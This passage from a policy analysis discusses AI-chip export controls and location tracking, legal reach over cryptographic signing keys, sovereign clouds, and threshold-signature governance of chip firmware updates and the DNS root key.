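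By 9 December 2026 the House's final version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, but Congress had not yet passed the bill. A vote was expected within days, according to the Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A year earlier NVIDIA, with White House support, had led a lobbying campaign that kept another chip measure out of the defence bill. This time lawmakers had just questioned Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, about chips reaching China. Prosecutors were also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, had been involved in smuggling NVIDIA products to China, which Megaspeed denies.

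### Is the technology ready?

Trade associations for the technology and semiconductor industries told Congress that location verification was untested and needed years of further review. They wanted proof that it worked "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. It also pointed out that NVIDIA had called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

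Foster said NVIDIA had privately told him that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and the conversation was private, but his account fits NVIDIA's public statement and the tracking software the company was already offering.

Even a feasible system of location checks could produce many false alarms at scale. Suppose the checks covered a million exported chips, and 1% failed to reply each month because of a network fault or a repair. The agency would receive 10,000 false alarms a month and have few staff to investigate them. The June text partly addresses this by allowing reasonable time to repair a mechanism before anyone has to report a failure. The risk of false alarms supports introducing the checks in stages, but it is a weak reason to wait years before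 starting.

### China summons NVIDIA

NVIDIA made the H20 chip for China, limiting its performance to comply with American export rules. The United States stopped its sale in April 2025 and agreed to allow it again in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no code or test results showing that the H20 contained either function.

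The statement about American lawmakers was true, as the public text of the Chip Security Act shows. The statement about experts resembles what Reuters had reported about Foster's plan, but those experts were discussing what NVIDIA could build from features its chips already had. The regulator therefore had good evidence that Washington might demand tracking, but it offered no evidence that NVIDIA had secretly installed it.

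NVIDIA said its products had no backdoors for remote access or control, and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to the Taipei Times (2025). Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post on 5 August that kill switches built into chips would give hackers and hostile states a target. He distinguished these switches from optional software that users control, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

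That same day Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, confirmed that the US government was discussing changes to software or to the chips themselves to improve location tracking. Even if NVIDIA's denial was true of the H20, it would give a Chinese buyer little assurance about the next chip, or even the next firmware update. NVIDIA would also have had difficulty proving its denial, because outsiders would need to inspect the firmware, which NVIDIA mostly keeps closed.

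According to press reports, China took more measures in 2025. In August officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip NVIDIA had made for China. By November the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

China then relaxed its position in January 2026 and let three of its largest technology companies buy NVIDIA's more powerful H200. Beijing was trying to balance its need for AI chips against the growth of its own industry, according to a Washington Examiner caption that cites Reuters. In July Beijing denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

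### What Fleet Intelligence does

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a free, optional service for companies that run many of its chips. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends data to NVIDIA about the chips' condition, including power use, errors and how busy they are. The service also uses attestation to check that the chips are genuine and that nobody has altered their firmware, and it estimates their location from the delay in their replies. At launch, NVIDIA said the program could only read data, and that neither NVIDIA nor anyone else could use it to disable a chip.

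The program is open source, so a customer can check what it sends, but not who sees the data after it reaches NVIDIA. American officials could use a data order to learn how heavily a foreign data centre is using its chips, which is a rough guide to whether it is training a large model. The service's attestations also depend on NVIDIA's keys, so a government that wanted false reports would need to compel only that company.

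On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. The tool would let these providers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, and that the company would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. It also announced a new national security team, whose members had worked in government and would deal with the intelligence community. This may reassure American auditors, but probably not a foreign government worried about espionage.

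The requirement weakens the distinction Reber drew in 2025. A cloud company in Jakarta can still read Fleet Intelligence's code, but it must now run the program to get NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA announced the program openly, and no public evidence shows that it can stop a chip, so it is not a secret backdoor.

The timing of the announcement suggests political pressure. It came in the same week that Huang testified to Congress, while lawmakers were negotiating the defence bill. NVIDIA said it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration against smuggling. NVIDIA also had a commercial motive, because better tracking could help it argue for fewer limits on its exports. The state may have gained a new means of access without having to order one.

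### The rule on remote access

Even perfect location checks would miss a Chinese laboratory that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, because the chips never leave their approved site. An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high.

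NVIDIA said it would apply the rule worldwide. It also supported efforts in Congress to give the rule "statutory authorization", which suggests the rule's current legal basis may be open to challenge. The Commerce Department's June letter about Anthropic's models raised a similar doubt.

Businesses in the affected countries have mixed feelings. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American computer equipment supplier with a regional base in Malaysia. He told Martin that he supported safeguards against smugglers but worried about "vilifying an entire region", because honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements. He was more positive about Fleet Intelligence, saying that if promising to install it would help customers get chips approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

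Rudometkin's employer is an American company, so it is a poor guide to what Asian governments think. Malaysia had already acted under its own law in July 2025, when it began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips. Such permits let a country act against smuggling without giving a foreign company a continuous record of its data centres.

### Does open tracking reduce smuggling?

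Openly specified tracking probably makes smuggling harder, but nobody has published figures on smuggling before and after its introduction. Under a universal requirement, 500 chips smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen would either stop replying or reply too slowly to confirm their location, and the exporter would have to explain why, even if no inspector had noticed the move. In CSET's simulations, timing checks also did better than inspections per dollar spent, although a simulation cannot show how real smugglers would respond.

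Publishing the method should not help smugglers much. The check relies on a private key inside the chip and on the speed of light, so it remains just as reliable when people know how it works. Publication also lets customers look for functions unrelated to location.

The tool's current coverage is a bigger weakness. NVIDIA sells millions of data-centre processors a year, so 100,000 is at most about 5% of one year's sales. While the tool was optional, a company planning to resell its chips illegally had good reason not to install it, so the first 100,000 were probably among the least likely to be diverted. The November requirement should reach riskier customers, but a broker can still avoid it by buying servers through a company that is not a neocloud. The Chip Security Act would apply more widely, since it covers exported data-centre chips whoever buys them.

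### Does American tracking drive buyers away?

The other claim is that any tracking run by one state's company will drive foreign buyers to chips beyond that state's reach. China's response to the H20 gives this some support, because the regulator cited the American tracking proposals and officials then steered buyers away from the chip. But China also wanted to build up its own chip industry, so it would have had reason to discourage American imports even if Congress had never discussed tracking. Its approval of H200 purchases six months after the summons also suggests that China could set aside its security fears when it needed computing power.

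The summons came before NVIDIA had released Fleet Intelligence. Not having a tracking tool was therefore not enough to avoid suspicion, because US lawmakers were proposing to require one. An announced tool that others can inspect might cause less suspicion than a denial nobody can check, but it would also confirm that an American company knows where its customers' chips are.

Tracking may also attract some buyers if it gets them more chips, as Rudometkin's readiness to install Fleet Intelligence in return for approvals suggests. The June text tells the commerce secretary to consider recommending looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued similarly in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that with verification "you can have your cake and eat it too".

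So the claim is too strong when applied to "any" tracking, but it describes a real risk where buyers have a good alternative. The bill's sponsors also saw that risk, and under the June text the secretary could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available without them. Until now, few buyers outside China have had a comparable alternative, so the effect on buyers should become clearer as Chinese chips improve. A buyer who switched to Chinese chips to escape American tracking would depend on a manufacturer legally required to help China's intelligence agencies.

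## Whose law reaches a key, and can moving it abroad protect it?

Tally might try to keep its signing key from its own government by locking it in a vault in another country. The police at home could no longer seize the key, but the government could still give Tally orders. If the directors can have the key brought back, or the engineers can use it over the internet, a court can order them to do so and punish them if they refuse. Courts in several countries therefore give much more weight to who controls the thing they want than to where it is.

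### The American control test

American courts developed this approach in cases about paper records. In the 1980s a grand jury investigating drug trafficking sent a subpoena, an order to produce evidence, to the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank. The grand jury wanted records from the bank's branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign law forbade it to hand them over, but an appeals court decided that the American interest in the records was stronger.

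Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities trading company, made a similar objection when a grand jury investigating tax evasion served its New York subsidiary with a subpoena for the parent's records. The company said that Swiss law prohibited it from producing them. The appeal court ruled against it in 1983, relying on the principle that a company must produce records it controls, wherever they are kept. The court had power over the Swiss parent partly because some of the alleged scheme took place in the United States.

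Lawyers call the test "possession, custody, or control". *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control" for Privacy Issues* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) distinguishes legal control, such as a parent company's right to direct a subsidiary, from day-to-day control, which is the practical ability to get at the material. Complete control of either kind is usually enough to meet the test. An American company almost certainly controls the data of its wholly owned British subsidiary. It may also control a British client's data if it handles that data as a regular part of its work, even though the client owns it. A company that has little or no access in practice may not meet the test.

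Many hardware modules are built so that nobody can copy the key out of them, but an engineer in Texas who can send messages to a module in Zurich for signing still has day-to-day control over what the key does. Moving the key abroad protects it only if Tally also gives up the right and the ability to use it. Another person or company must then hold that power, and they will also be subject to a government's laws.

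### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a drug suspect's emails. Microsoft handed over what it stored in the United States but refused to produce emails from its server in Ireland. It argued that the Stored Communications Act did not apply abroad, and that the Marc Rich ruling covered a company's own business records, not its customers' private papers. The government replied that the disclosure would happen in the United States, because Microsoft could retrieve the emails from there.

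A district court agreed with the government, but an appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016. Judge Lynch agreed with the result but doubted that a provider's choice of server location should decide such cases. At least five federal courts elsewhere sided with the government in similar disputes.

The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. The next month, before the Court had ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which made the case moot. The Act requires communications and cloud providers to disclose customers' messages and records that they control, whether located "within or outside of the United States" (PolicyRisk, *Title 18, §2713*). Hemmings and colleagues conclude that the Act mainly confirmed what most courts had already held.

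The CLOUD Act is narrower than its reputation in Europe. It covers the disclosure of messages and customer information, and does not require anyone to sign anything. Tally's own signing key is not obviously customer information. The warrant for Lavabit's keys relied on the law that the CLOUD Act later amended, but the appeal court did not rule on whether that law authorized the warrant. A subpoena for the company's own records, as in the Marc Rich case, might be a more promising way to demand the key.

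The Act also lets a provider, in limited circumstances, ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. In other conflicts with foreign law, the provider can appeal to comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' laws. The court may then consider each state's vital interests, the hardship to the company, where the required act would take place and the nationality of the person who must perform it. The Bank of Nova Scotia asked a court to weigh factors like these and lost.

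### When two states give opposite orders

Suppose an American court orders a cloud company to produce a French citizen's files from a data centre in Paris. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, makes a foreign court's order enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Under such a treaty, American prosecutors would ask the French authorities for the files.

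The GDPR allows transfers on some other grounds. In a brief to the Supreme Court in the Microsoft case, the European Commission pointed to exceptions for important public interests, which can include fighting serious crime, and for a company's own compelling interests. If no exception applies, the cloud company must choose which law to break. It could face daily fines for contempt, like those imposed on Lavabit, if it defies the American court, or a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it obeys.

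The GDPR protects personal data, and a signing key contains none. The EU's Data Act is more useful because it requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or member-state law. Neither law helps much if a government order goes to an engineer in America who can operate the key remotely.

European states also claim power over data held abroad. Belgian courts have ordered Yahoo and Skype to produce evidence stored outside Belgium. A 2023 EU regulation lets the authorities of one member state order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever it is stored. Britain's notice to Apple reportedly covered iCloud users worldwide. A company that moved its keys from Virginia to Brussels would face the control test there too.

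### What Microsoft could not guarantee

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's legal director, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he was asked about data that Microsoft held through UGAP, which buys services for schools, town halls and other public bodies. Asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass this data to foreign authorities without French consent, he replied, "No, I can't guarantee that," as quoted in Brussels Signal's *Digital vassals French government exposes citizens data to US* (2025).

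His answer describes a legal possibility and does not show that Microsoft has handed over French public data. Eleven months later, Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, said under oath that the company had never done so. Asked about private companies, she mentioned one case in three years. Her testimony is in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the record of a hearing with Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

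The lawmakers also asked whether the companies would have to obey an American judge after losing every appeal. De Bilbao said that Microsoft challenges such demands in court and often lacks the technical means to comply. AWS said the situation had never arisen. Google's representative said the company cooperates with judges in every country where it operates, including America. Any lawful business would be expected to do the same, and a French provider would have to give the same answer about French judges. For a verification body, though, a record of past restraint is a poor substitute for a guarantee, because a single secret order could be enough to falsify a report.

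### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The sanctions barred Americans and American companies from providing him with services. In May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

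Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. According to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, Microsoft had stayed in contact with the ICC while "disconnecting" Khan's account. The two statements are compatible, because the court could keep its service while one official lost his.

It is less clear who made the decision. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported that Microsoft suspended the account and said it had consulted the court. In February 2026 a Microsoft witness told British MPs that the ICC had turned off the account, "not Microsoft". The company later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in that evidence and asked Parliament to correct the record, according to The Register's summary in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*.

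No public evidence shows an order addressed to Microsoft. The sanctions applied to every American company, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, so each had to work out for itself what it could still do. This encourages overcompliance, in which companies cut off more than the law requires. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven ICC officials, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. One was the French judge Nicolas Guillou, and when the French lawmakers asked whether he could now open a Gmail account, Google's representative confirmed that he could not.

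Fortune reported that Microsoft has promised to contest in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations. That promise has some value, but Yahoo also contested the directives it received and had to comply during its appeal.

### What a sovereign cloud changes

Cloud companies have responded to these fears by offering "sovereign" services and promising to keep data and operations under local control. These services differ most in who owns them.

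AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with the first data centres in Germany. Its managers and staff work in Europe, and a new company there manages the security keys. The service has its own copy of the source code, and AWS says this would let it keep running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. Customers would get twelve months' notice before AWS ended any service. But Amazon still owns the business, and by the reasoning of Hemmings and colleagues, an American court would almost certainly treat a wholly owned subsidiary's data as within the parent's control. AWS's best answer is its claim that its hardware prevents its own operators from reading customers' data, so it would have nothing readable to hand over.

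S3NS, a French service that runs Google's software, goes further. The defence company Thales controls it, while Google has a 5% stake and an observer's seat without a vote or veto. Google leaves each software update on a quarantined server, and Thales alone decides whether to install it. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu to offer Microsoft's software. Microsoft owns no shares in Bleu, which has no physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud. Google or Microsoft would have difficulty obtaining data from either service to comply with an American order.

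Both still need American updates. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for twelve months if there is a problem with the updates. Microsoft's technology director in France told the Assemblée nationale that systems without updates do not stop overnight, and that serious risks would take six months or more to build up. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, cited an estimate by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, that attackers find and exploit an unpatched flaw in five days on average. Five days is the safer assumption for a body that intelligence services would want to attack.

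Customers can protect stored data on any of these services by holding the encryption keys themselves. Microsoft says it cannot unlock such data, though its technology director did not know what share of customers use the option. But holding the keys does not keep a service running. The worldwide withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 also cut off users whose data nobody had asked for.

A "sovereign" cloud is sovereign for a particular state. The French state is the largest shareholder in Thales, which may reassure a French ministry using S3NS. A Chinese or American government that relied on a count produced on S3NS would only be exchanging one foreign state's influence for another's.

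### A key in Geneva

Suppose an independent body in Geneva checks how much computation AI laboratories use and signs the results. It keeps its signing key in a hardware module in its office. Three employees, an American, a Chinese citizen and a Swiss citizen, can operate the module. The software that calculates each result runs on servers rented from an American company and sends the result to the module for signing. An Australian company made the module and supplies its firmware updates. The chips in all this equipment come from a factory in Taiwan.

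The table lists what each state could try to obtain from a person or company it can reach. Courts would not necessarily uphold every order.

| Link | State | Disclosure | Misuse | Silence | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and Swiss employee | Switzerland | Search the office | Order a false signature | Forbid staff to speak | Seize the module |
| American employee | United States | Demand what the employee knows | Press the employee to sign | Seal a court order | Use sanctions to ban Americans from working for the body |
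| Chinese employee | China | Demand information under the National Intelligence Law | Demand help with a false signature | Rely on the same law's duty of secrecy | Tell the employee to stop work |
| Rented servers | United States | Obtain data the company can reach | Have the total changed before the module signs it | Forbid the company to tell its customer | Make the company end the service |
| Module's firmware | Australia | Order an update that leaks the key | Order an update that signs hidden messages | Prosecute anyone who reveals the notice | Order an update that disables the module |
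| Chips | Taiwan | Little prospect | Have a flaw built into later chips | Forbid the factory to speak | Stop deliveries |

Some entries are much more plausible than others. The duty on Chinese citizens is broad, and American sanctions have already cut ICC officials off from American services. Some American criminal laws apply abroad, as the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2023) explains, but no American law clearly compels a citizen in Geneva to sign a false report. Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses might block the altered firmware. Taiwan could delay the replacement of broken equipment but would struggle to affect chips already in use.

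The rented servers are the weakest point, because anyone who can change the total before it reaches the module does not need access to the key.

Jurisdictional exposure is therefore the set of states whose law or force can reach a key, its holders or the means of using it. It has five parts:

- **People:** the states that can punish or put pressure on those who operate the key, through their citizenship, travel or families.
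- **Company:** the states where the organisation, its owners or its branches are based. If the Geneva body opened a New York office, American prosecutors could try to reach its Swiss records as they reached Marc Rich's.
- **Premises:** the state whose police can enter the building.
- **Suppliers:** the states that can give orders to the companies providing servers, chips and other services.
- **Update channel:** the states that can give orders to whoever signs new software for the equipment.

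Force matters as well as law. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would stop chip deliveries without any legal order.

The Geneva body is exposed to Switzerland, the United States, China, Australia and Taiwan. If it moved its office and module to Singapore, Singapore would replace Switzerland as the state with power over the premises, and the other four states would keep the power they have now. Buying its own servers would protect it more, because the American cloud company could no longer alter the totals. The body could also require two employees of different nationalities to approve each signature, or split the key between holders in different states.

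### How far immunity helps

States could also make the Geneva body an international organisation by treaty. A host country usually promises not to enter such an organisation's premises or open its archives without permission, and not to try its staff for their official acts. This would remove most of the Swiss entries from the table for as long as Switzerland kept these promises. If China joined the treaty and granted the staff the same protection, its citizen in Geneva would have a legal reason to refuse a demand from Beijing, but might still be too afraid to refuse.

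Immunity protects the organisation and its staff only against states that have agreed to respect it, and it does not normally extend to suppliers. The ICC is an international organisation with a supportive host country, but the United States, which is not a member, could still punish American companies for serving the court's officials. The Dutch government responded by talking to service providers in the hope of preventing overcompliance. In September 2025 Reuters reported that Trump was considering sanctions on the whole court, which Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer at the University of Reading, said would "bring things to a halt".

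The court has since tried to depend less on American suppliers. It reportedly made backup copies of evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with it, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German public company. Large organisations can make such a change. The French gendarmerie began moving to free software in the 2000s, and fewer than 2% of its workstations still have Microsoft Office, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. But the ICC has other links to the United States. In 2022 it signed a five-year contract with a Chicago company for the system its prosecutors use to store and analyse evidence.

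## Can keys be divided so that no single state can misuse them?

The Geneva body could divide the power to sign among organisations in several states instead of keeping one key in one office. The organisations would produce a threshold signature, which requires a set number of them to take part. A government that compelled one organisation would still need several others, some of them under governments hostile to it.

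Several proposals for AI oversight use this idea. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a design for licensing the computation of AI agents, treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the real governing authority, and suggests that one way to hold the key is to require a threshold number of stakeholders' representatives to act together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists shared cryptographic control of training runs among its mechanisms. Under *Governable AI* (2025), M of N authorised people would have to sign any new rules for an AI system, using private keys kept on USB devices. The key holders' locations matter as much as their number, because seven officials in one ministry could satisfy such a requirement while their government could give orders to all seven.

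### How several holders make one signature

Tally's miniature key shows how sharing can work. To sign the fingerprint 4, Tally raised it to the power of its private key, 7, and kept the remainder after dividing by 33. Suppose three organisations hold the numbers 2, 4 and 1, which add up to 7. They raise the fingerprint to the powers of their own numbers and get 16, 256 and 4. The product of these results is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, the same signature as before. None of them has to show its number to the others. With real keys, each part would be far too long to guess.

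This version needs all three holders. To let any two of several holders sign, a designer can hide the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and give each holder a different point on the line. Two points are enough to determine the line, but one is not, because infinitely many lines pass through it. To require five holders, the designer uses a curve that takes five points to determine. In a well-designed scheme, each holder uses its own point to compute part of the signature, so the holders never combine their points and the complete key need not exist anywhere.

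A simpler method gives each holder a separate key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a chip would check the signatures. The chip stores a list of approved public keys and tests each signature against it. It ignores unknown signers and repeat signatures, and installs the update once it has counted enough valid ones. This takes more data than a single combined signature, but anyone can see who signed.

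### Forging and blocking

With n holders and a threshold of t, any t holders can sign. If n − t + 1 holders refuse, only t − 1 remain, too few to sign. With seven holders and a threshold of five, a government can forge an approval by compelling five holders to sign, or stop every update by compelling three to refuse. The table covers other thresholds.

| Signatures required from seven holders | Holders needed to forge | Holders needed to block | Most holders one state can reach without being able to do either |
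|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The number of holders needed to forge and the number needed to block add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold makes forgery harder but blocking easier. A system is safe from both only if no state or alliance can reach enough holders to do either. If the strongest alliance can reach c holders, the threshold must be at least c + 1, and the remaining holders must be able to meet it when those c refuse, which requires at least 2c + 1 holders in total. For example, protection against an alliance that can reach three holders requires seven holders and a threshold of four.

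A higher threshold makes sense where forgery would do more harm than delay, as with Tally's counter. It also makes it harder to sign two conflicting versions. If five of seven holders must sign, any two groups of signers overlap, and at least three holders would have to sign both versions. If only three must sign, two groups with no member in common could approve different versions.

Counting the holders a state can reach means looking at people, owners, premises, suppliers and update channels, as in the Geneva example. Suppose the seven holders are in the United States, Britain, China, India, Brazil, Switzerland and Kenya, so that on paper each state has one share. If the Swiss and Kenyan holders sign on servers rented from an American company, the United States may be able to reach three holders, which is enough to block. With British cooperation it could reach four. If the Brazilian holder's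 hardware module also takes its firmware from an American manufacturer, it could reach five, and the arrangement would have failed to keep the shares under seven independent states.

### Joint signing of flexHEG updates

FlexHEG, the proposed guard processor sealed in with an AI chip, would accept new rules only if all or a large fraction of the participating states had signed them. The basic version in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* requires every change to be signed by all of a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs. Smaller states could share one approver's seat.

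Unanimity gives the best protection against forgery, since a government would have to compel or persuade every approver. It also means that the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. The alternative is to require only k of n votes, with some states possibly holding more votes than others. According to the proposal, major states would probably resist this unless each had enough votes to block changes alone, because the others might, for example, agree to slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses. The appendix says that blocking a change takes n − k votes, but it takes one more. With seven votes and a threshold of five, two refusals still leave five signatures.

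Blocking an update would do more damage here than with ordinary software, because flexHEG chips may lock down when their firmware expires. If every approver must sign, any one of them could cause a lockdown by refusing. The danger is greatest if that approver has found a way around the controls on its own chips, which would keep running while its rivals' chips stopped.

The proposed remedy is a separate approval threshold for extending the current rules. Suppose there are seven approvers, and all seven must sign new rules, but any four can extend the old ones. This is an improvement because one state can still block new rules, but stopping the chips takes four refusals. The remedy works less well with few approvers. If there are only three blocs and two must agree to an extension, any two can make demands of the third.

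Extensions also give states a way to cheat. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public, secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres. Chips could use attestation to show which version they were running, but the state might claim that the chips still running the old one had been lost in transit. The authors suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guard processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver could not produce two conflicting documents. They leave the details to further research.

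Emergency repairs are harder to handle because they need the same signatures as any other update, and a state that is exploiting a serious firmware flaw can refuse to sign the fix. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring fewer signatures for minor changes, such as moving a setting within a fixed range. A chip can check that a setting stays within its range, but it cannot check whether a new program described as a security repair really is one. Requiring fewer signatures for urgent repairs would therefore also reduce the number needed to install a malicious program disguised as a repair.

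For operating licences, the designers suggest almost the opposite rule. A signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so it would be disabled only if all of them refused to sign. This protects owners well against a hostile shutdown, but a single friendly government could keep a banned chip in use.

A state that wanted to leave the agreement could not rewrite the rules on the chips it already had. It would have to make or buy chips without the guard, and according to the paper, no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Leaving would therefore be slow, giving other states time to react. But the departing state would still have its signing key. An update can change the list of approvers, but if updates require unanimity, a state can't be removed without its own signature. Under a five-of-seven rule the others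 could remove it, but any five could also expel two members that had done nothing wrong, or replace the list with names of their own. A government that forged the required signatures even once could also replace the list, and so gain lasting control.

The designers also consider permanent minimum rights that would keep small computations possible even after an update expired. States might then accept majority voting more readily. Such a guarantee would be technically difficult, and nobody could force a repair if the permanent part had a flaw.

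### The internet's root key

The internet already depends on a signing key that people from many countries help to control. The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A security extension lets computers check the answers through a chain of signatures that leads to one root key. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, manages this key through its affiliate PTI.

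Since 2010, PTI and its predecessor have used the key in public ceremonies, usually four a year, and IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 61 up to April 2026. In a typical ceremony, staff use the root key to sign the working keys that will protect the top of the naming system for the next three months. Davies (2020) describes the procedure from the operator's side in *Root KSK Management in 2020*. Staff follow a script that lists every step while outside witnesses watch in the room and online. Anyone present can interrupt. The operator publishes the videos, scripts and software.

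Hardware modules in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, hold the key. A module can destroy the key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), switching on a module takes three of seven officers, none of whom may be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the American company that manages the working keys. In 2020 the officers for the California site lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the United States, according to Domain Incite.

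Each module contains the whole key, so this is not a threshold signature, although it resembles one. The officers' cards only switch the module on. RIPE NCC (2020) explains that each card stays in a deposit box in a safe at the site, and the officer takes home only the metal key to the box. The policy requires everything needed to use the root key to be stored at each site, and sets the same published PIN, 11223344, for every card. Anyone who controls the building and has enough time and a drill could therefore use the root key without the officers.

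The operator has done some of this for legitimate reasons. Staff had already drilled open the boxes of two officers who resigned. In February 2020 a safe's lock failed the day before a ceremony, and a locksmith needed about 20 hours over two days to open it. Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. Kisteleki (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, asked how a staff-only ceremony would use the absent officers' credentials. Four officers sent their box keys to staff members, who stood in for them while they watched by video. The staff signed nine months of keys instead of three, in case they could not meet again. Davies called the dispersal of roles around the world "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from a crisis like this.

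The United States could order PTI's staff to open the safes and forbid them to talk about it. No public evidence shows that it has done so, and the legality of such an order would be disputed. It could also keep foreign officers out, since IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires them to have a valid US visa if they need one. Refusing entry to five of the seven would prevent a normal ceremony, although the emergency procedures might let the staff continue alone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025) gives all critical decisions about the key to a committee of ICANN and PTI representatives, so the officers abroad have no vote.

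Secret use of the key would probably leave traces, such as broken seals or drilled boxes, that the officers might notice at the next ceremony. Davies says the design mainly guards against undetected access, because the operator can replace a key once it knows of the misuse. But replacement is slow. Staff generated the newest key in April 2024, and it replaced the old one only on 11 October 2026. The change reportedly affected some systems, and the operator plans to revoke the old key in January 2027, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. An emergency replacement could be faster but would probably break more systems.

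One part of the arrangement does cross borders. Seven other people keep smart cards themselves, and if the modules fail, five of them must bring their cards together to unlock the backups. But the encrypted backups are also in the two American buildings. In *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, Davies asked whether to use sites elsewhere. More sites would make ceremonies easier to hold, but would cost more, give attackers more targets, and leave each site unattended for longer.

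AI oversight would do well to copy the openness of the ceremonies, but not their way of keeping keys. If seven holders each kept a separate key in their own country, no single building would contain enough keys to sign.

### Measures that expose or stop a bad update

Even when a key is well divided, five honest holders could approve a harmful update because they did not understand it. Several other measures help with this, though many only reveal an abuse after it has happened.

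| Measure | What it can prevent | What it can only reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of signed updates | A secret update for one target, if chips refuse unlogged software | A harmful update that is in the log | Delay, and early warning to attackers about flaws under repair |
| Reproducible builds | Nothing, unless holders or chips reject a mismatch | Software that differs from its published source code | Publishing the code and controlling every build tool |
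| Open designs | Weaknesses that reviewers find before manufacture | Weaknesses that they find later | Slower development and fewer trade secrets |
| Independent inspection of chips | Delivery of a batch that fails | Altered chips already in use | Inspectors in factories, and destroyed samples |
| Keys the provider cannot reach | Surrender of those keys by the provider | Nothing | No recovery of lost keys, and less help for lawful investigations |
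| Statements that no secret order has arrived | Nothing | Possibly, that an order has arrived | Legal risk and false alarms |

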